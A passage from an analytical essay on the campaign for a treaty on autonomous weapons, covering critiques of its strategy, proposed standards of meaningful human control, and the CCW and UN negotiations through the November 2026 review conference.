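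Bolton has kept working with people who question the movement's assumptions. In 2026 he and six others edited *Disarmament in an Age of Militarism*, which reexamines the ideas behind disarmament and how it is practised. One of his co-editors was Neil Cooper, a scholar who has criticised humanitarian arms control.

### The comparison with blinding lasers and landmines

Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, and Sauer raise the more practical objection that the campaign has copied the earlier bans even though its own problem is different. They compare autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines and with blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995, looking at how campaigners presented each issue, which actors they mobilised and which institutions they used.

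| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A single, familiar injury: permanent blindness | Lost limbs, with photographs of victims and data from field hospitals | No typical injury, no images of victims and no clear category of weapon |
| Actors | Sweden, France and the Red Cross, with some NGO support | More than 1,000 organisations, with Canada leading the final talks | 160 NGOs and 30 supportive states, but no leading state |
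| Institution | CCW | CCW, then the Ottawa process | CCW |

Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with the campaign's work on actors. It had lobbied governments, educated diplomats and recruited experts, much as earlier campaigns had. They criticized how it handled the issue and the institution. Like opponents of mines, the campaign had argued that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. It wanted a conventional prohibition treaty, and when the CCW moved slowly, it began to talk about leaving.

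The argument about civilians suited landmines because campaigners could show what mines did to people. It is weaker against autonomous weapons because they might improve. Bolton and Nash had described how to ban a weapon that was already hurting people, so two of their conditions for success are also hard to meet. In 2020 there was no body of data on casualties from autonomous weapons, and survivors could not drive a campaign against weapons that had few or no known victims.

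The laser ban is the better precedent for a weapon not yet in wide use, but it took a different kind of campaign. Diplomats first discussed lasers in the 1970s as one of several future weapons, and the problem seemed less urgent than napalm. The Red Cross later concentrated on blindness, which anyone can imagine. It held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments instead of shaming them. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it.

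American support, however, required a narrower ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and their version prevailed. A CCW negotiation can bring in a major military power, but that power may get to decide how much the treaty covers. At Ottawa, supporters of a ban got a broader treaty but lost the major powers' support.

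#### What Rosert and Sauer recommend

Rosert and Sauer's first recommendation is to argue that machines violate human dignity when they decide whom to kill. Better sensors would not answer this objection, and they expect the public to react to it strongly. They cite the campaign's polling, in which majorities in many countries opposed the weapons, mainly because the weapons would cross a moral line. But dignity is a difficult basis for a treaty. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, so a government could reasonably ask why killing a soldier with a robot violates his dignity if killing him with a shell does not.

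This criticism applies less to Bolton than to some other campaigners. In their 2012 appeal, Bolton, Nash and Moyes had already argued that people should make these decisions even if they make them imperfectly.

Rosert and Sauer also want the campaign to replace its call for a ban with a call for a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control. They reason that autonomy is a function and not a type of weapon, a point Sauer repeated in 2024. They acknowledge that the campaign had already included such an obligation in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty.

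Finally, they advise the campaign to stay in the CCW and press for majority voting, pointing out that consensus there is a tradition and not strictly required by the convention. But states that rely on the consensus rule to block a treaty would have strong reason to defend the rule.

Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave because the campaign had too few supporting states and, above all, lacked a "champion state" such as Canada at Ottawa or Norway at Oslo. However, the 30 states that supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020 outnumbered the 25 that had backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions before Norway issued its invitation. Rosert and Sauer reply that the cluster munitions group included several European middle powers and was gaining momentum. Their argument supports Bolton and Nash's account, in which a capable state partner does work that NGOs can't do themselves.

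#### How far three cases can settle it

Comparing three cases guards against treating one campaign's habits as general rules. For example, the laser case shows that a pre-emptive ban is possible and that campaigners can sometimes get one within the CCW.

Rosert and Sauer go further and say their study confirms that the parts of a strategy they examined are necessary. But they describe the laser campaign, which succeeded, as less concerted than the others and its forum as "not particularly favorable", which counts against their claim. They also compare autonomous weapons only with successful campaigns, so they can't tell whether failed ones had the same strengths. A failed campaign would have been a valuable fourth case. They do accept that their method can't rank the parts or identify a sufficient combination.

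Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so this criticism also comes from inside the movement. He and Rosert share the campaign's aim of a binding treaty but disagree with it about how to get one.

### The case for the campaign's approach

*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is the best answer to Rosert and Sauer from the campaign's side, though it does not reply to them directly. Bonnie Docherty, its lead author, and a student interviewed 14 campaigners, including three from Stop Killer Robots but not Bolton.

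Docherty and her colleagues argue that humanitarian disarmament has lasted because it adapts, which offers a reply to the charge of copying. Besides three weapons bans, the movement has produced an arms trade treaty and a political declaration that addresses bombing and shelling in towns and cities. If they are right, campaigners inherited a set of methods rather than a fixed plan. The campaign's turn towards human control is consistent with this, though it could equally support critics such as Rosert and Sauer.

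The guide also distinguishes the merits of a cause from the rules of the forum that considers it. Docherty and her colleagues blame Russia for using the consensus rule to block progress in the CCW, and point to wide support in the UN General Assembly. They add that governments negotiated the cluster munition ban in the wake of the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, so international tension does not rule out a treaty. This fairly answers the claim that slow talks prove the strategy is bad. But consensus also held up the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, until a government offered to host talks elsewhere.

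The clinic suggests reminding Canada and Norway of their leadership in the earlier bans, which fits Rosert and Sauer's finding that both countries were relatively quiet on autonomous weapons. It also recommends regional meetings, which can build unity among states and give the Global South more influence. Costa Rica, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago have already hosted such meetings on autonomous weapons, and Austria has hosted a global one.

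The clinic also wants campaigners to focus less on diplomats and more on politicians and voters at home. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion told the interviewers campaigners should speak "less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The guide recommends explaining how arms control can serve a country's security, because humanitarian arguments may not persuade a frightened public. This advice looks sensible given the five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty.

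Fourteen interviews with committed campaigners are good evidence of how the movement sees its problems, but not of whether its remedies work. The clinic did not interview any serving diplomats or defence officials, whose decisions the campaign needs to change. Their accounts would help show whether Canada and Norway held back because campaigners used the wrong arguments or because those governments had other reasons that no campaign could easily overcome.

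## The proposed treaty and the record of the negotiations

*Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons* (Bolton, Byrne and colleagues, January 2021) proposes a treaty that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over each individual attack and would prohibit any weapon that makes such control impossible. Rosert and Sauer, by contrast, advised the campaign to ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban. Bolton and his five co-authors wrote the paper after three discussions that the New York office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held with diplomats, UN officials, academics, campaigners and people from industry. The six authors speak only for themselves, and not all the other participants agreed with them.

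### What control would require

Diplomats like the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it is vague, so governments that disagree about the details can all endorse it. Bolton and colleagues give up that advantage and list conditions:

- A person supervises the attack live, from the moment someone activates the weapon until the attack ends, and knows what the weapon is doing.
- A reliable communications link connects that person to the weapon.
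- The person has enough time to make a real decision about the target.
- The person can step in and deactivate the weapon.

They add that requiring at least one operator per weapon "may help". Operators would also need training in how the software fails, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion and ignore evidence against it.

Suppose an army sends 40 drones against a column of vehicles. It fails the ratio with 4 operators, each watching ten drones, but passes with 40. If the enemy then jams the link to one drone, its operator can no longer call it off or see what it is about to hit. That drone breaks the rule if it carries on, even though the army still has an operator for every weapon. Designing the drone to abort whenever it loses its link would arguably satisfy the rule, but anyone with a jammer could then stop the attack. This condition would be a major drawback for armies,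 which want autonomy partly so that drones can keep working through jamming.

The ratio is a crude test. Four operators who release the drones one at a time, with several minutes for each, may have more control than 40 who get two seconds each.

Bolton and colleagues also want the operator to be "in the loop", taking part in the decision, not just "on the loop", watching a machine that acts by itself. A weapon is hardly autonomous on the campaign's definition if a person takes part in every decision to attack. The duty to keep control would therefore forbid most of what a ban would, though it sounds milder.

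The exception is for weapons that defend a fixed point or a ship, such as anti-missile systems. Bolton and colleagues would allow these to fire by themselves if a responsible person watches continuously and can interrupt them, and if they also have a routine mode in which they fire only after a person confirms. The exception covers missile defence, which Bolton, Moyes and Nash had left for later in their 2012 appeal.

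The wording may leave another gap, because a gun that guards a base by shooting at anyone who approaches could arguably count as point defence too. Human Rights Watch (2022) described a treaty that would cover that gun through a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, but the 2021 proposal has no such prohibition.

#### A graduated alternative

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that one standard can suit every weapon. They adapt a scale by ICRAC's Noel Sharkey, with five levels of control:

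1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within limits set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences against missiles and other objects, and level 3 in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the time and area are so limited that a human is still clearly making the decision.

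The two models treat a homing missile differently. A pilot picks out a tank and fires, and the missile follows the tank by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini class this as level 1 because a person chose the target. It is doubtful that the missile meets the 2021 conditions, since many such missiles cannot be called back. Bolton and colleagues apply the duty they propose to weapons "capable of operating autonomously", but they don't discuss whether homing counts, which a government with thousands of these missiles would want to know before signing.

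Amoroso and Tamburrini's model fits existing arsenals better, but it would require negotiators to write many separate rules. It would also change the effect of a veto. Once the strict default was in force, a state that refused to agree to an exception would keep control strict, whereas in the CCW a state that refuses to agree blocks new rules. The difficulty is getting states to accept the default.

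### Help for victims

Bolton and colleagues also suggested in 2021 that the treaty should require states to provide a remedy, including victim assistance, to people harmed in violation of it. Bolton returned to the subject in 2025 with Hayes and Kube in *Considering Victim Assistance and Remediation Provisions for a Treaty on Killer Robots*, a paper for the institute he co-directs at Pace. Remediation here means cleaning up environmental damage.

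Bolton (2025) presented the paper to diplomats in New York on 13 May 2025, in *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*. He told them that talks on autonomous weapons had neglected both subjects, which went against a trend of almost three decades. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty introduced victim assistance, and the 2008 cluster munition convention made it a much fuller obligation. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how a civilian disabled by an autonomous drone would get medical care and see those responsible prosecuted.

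Bolton also warned against a "copy and paste" of older provisions. Mines and unexploded bomblets stay in the ground, so the older treaties concentrate on clearing land and caring for people nearby. Harm from autonomous weapons may spread further, for example if a ship's fuel drifts into several countries' waters. It may also be hard to tell who counts as a victim. Someone who steps on a mine knows what caused the injury, but someone hit by a drone can't tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the proof may be in the attacker's computer. Bolton pointed to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities as a possible complement, which makes sense because a person's need for rehabilitation does not depend on who chose the target.

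The nuclear weapons ban, which Bolton also worked for, places the main responsibility for victims and contaminated land on the states where they are, even if another state exploded the bomb. *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it*, a critique of those provisions, finds the reasons for this arrangement weak. The usual defence is that the affected state can reach its own citizens and that the attacker may never join the treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same problem of assigning responsibility, which Bolton's statement raises as a question but does not answer.

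Bolton conceded that there were few victims so far, because autonomous weapons had "not yet been widely deployed". A day earlier, at the same meeting, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had said that these weapons were no longer a future problem and cited reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. Both statements can be true, because a weapon can be in use without being widely used, and the coalition's phrase "concerning levels of autonomy" may include systems that still need a person's approval. By 2026 the Red Cross was less cautious than Bolton had been, and ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and spreading fast. That strengthens his case for planning victim assistance but makes it harder to call a ban pre-emptive.

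### From guiding principles to an expert text

In September 2020, Bolton wrote for ICRAC that the big military powers in the CCW were "abusing the rule of consensus decisionmaking" and stalling to protect their weapons research. In January 2021, he and his co-authors still called a new CCW protocol the most likely route to a treaty. They said more ambitious states might "in time" consider a process under the General Assembly, or one like the Ottawa or Oslo processes.

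They had some reason to try the CCW first. Its parties had adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, and about 40 governments in the Alliance for Multilateralism were championing them. Twenty of the Alliance's supporters had also called for a ban. Under one principle, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Bolton and colleagues reported that most participants in the 2020 discussions thought a good-faith reading of the principles required progress towards a binding treaty.

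The text gives this reading limited support. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not mention meaningful human control. The parties also adopted the principles without prejudice to the result of later talks. A government could accept all 11 and still oppose a treaty. The last principle also describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue, which helps anyone who wants to keep the talks there.

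Bolton and colleagues had wanted "tangible progress" by the CCW's review conference in December 2021, but the parties agreed only to keep talking. According to Fortune (2021), the American representative called the result "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, while Sharkey called it a complete failure. Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority, including the United States and Russia, for using consensus to hold the majority hostage. The following year, Human Rights Watch argued for negotiating outside the CCW.

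The talks became more specific in 2023, when the parties told their expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024, the group's Dutch chair revised a draft with delegates session by session. Some delegates preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to the campaign's phrase. In consultations in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that failed to allow either, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

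#### The General Assembly as a second forum

In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, setting up informal consultations in New York. Bolton addressed these talks in May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted officials from 96 countries, at least two dozen of which were outside the CCW. Delegates could discuss policing, borders and human rights, whereas the CCW had concentrated on the laws of war. Acheson (2025) reported in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* that several states and NGOs proposed duties to help victims and repair the environment. Bolton told the meeting that the expert group in Geneva had not yet discussed these matters, and that this showed the value of the new forum.

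Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any parallel track, according to Acheson. Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the expert group would set the work back. Most participants answered that the two forums complemented each other. The consultations widened the discussion, but they were not negotiations, so they do not show whether a General Assembly process would produce a treaty.

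The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set dates for 2026.

#### The September 2026 report

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. Its chair told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, although the session ran into the early hours of the next day. The report characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human judgment and control, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

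Agreement on these points required concessions. According to Human Rights Watch, states including Russia and the United States insisted on removing references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and on narrowing the text from all international law to the laws of war. Bolton and colleagues had based their proposal on human rights law as well as the laws of war, and had wanted designers to guard against operators trusting software too much.

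Governments interpret even the remaining words on control differently. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, Türkiye understands them to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The 2021 proposal's first condition is live supervision from activation to the end of the attack. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report while rejecting much of what Bolton means by control.

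### How many states want a treaty

Supporters could still point to a growing majority, though its size depends on what is counted, and most of the counts come from the campaign or its members. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, found that 130 states had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. It separately counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, though some of them had not explicitly said that the result should be binding. Of the 76, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

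The General Assembly's First Committee voted on 29 October 2026 to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favour. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In November the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

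| Date | States | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | More than 70 | Regard a new treaty as necessary | Human Rights Watch |
| May 2025 | More than 120 | Support calls to negotiate a treaty | Human Rights Watch |
| 4 September 2026 | 130 | Have expressed general support for a binding instrument | Automated Decision Research |
| 4 September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Support negotiations based on the expert group's text | Automated Decision Research |
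| 29 October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Voted on a resolution urging the CCW to negotiate an instrument | Løvold |
| Mid-November 2026 | 98 | Support for a binding instrument midway through the CCW review conference | Stop Killer Robots |

The drop from 130 to 98 probably reflects CCW membership rather than 32 governments changing their minds. The lower figure refers to a CCW conference, and many supporters of a treaty are not parties to the CCW. The 163 votes for the resolution cannot all be counted as support for a ban, because it asked for "an instrument", and a government can vote for that while hoping for voluntary guidelines.

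### The November 2026 review conference

Before the conference, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year deadline and said that states should reject a mandate with no specified outcome.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to Schialer's proposal. A clear majority backed it early in the week. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument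 that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

Løvold wants a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni was more hopeful about the result, and expected the new talks to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states could regulate. That resembles the two-part structure of the 2021 proposal, though Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had argued for something similar.

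Dropping the word "protocol" probably matters more than dropping "negotiate". Diplomats can bargain over a text without calling it negotiation, but a CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, while an "instrument" might only offer guidance. Even under Schialer's mandate, the CCW's practice would have allowed Russia or the United States to let negotiations run for two years and then veto the protocol.

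The record therefore supports Bolton's complaint about the consensus rule better than it supports his and his co-authors' recommendation to negotiate a protocol. Two review conferences have since passed without agreeing to negotiate one. "Abuse" is still a contestable word for how states have used the rule, since campaigners welcomed the same rule when it stopped the 2011 proposal on cluster munitions. But blocking an agenda, as Russia did, is harder to defend than voting against a treaty one dislikes.

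Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, a step Bolton and colleagues thought some might eventually take. It is unclear how many governments would negotiate a treaty without Russia and the United States, since none of the published counts measures this. The October resolution asked the CCW itself to negotiate, and 47 countries endorsed a joint statement in September that specified talks "within the CCW".
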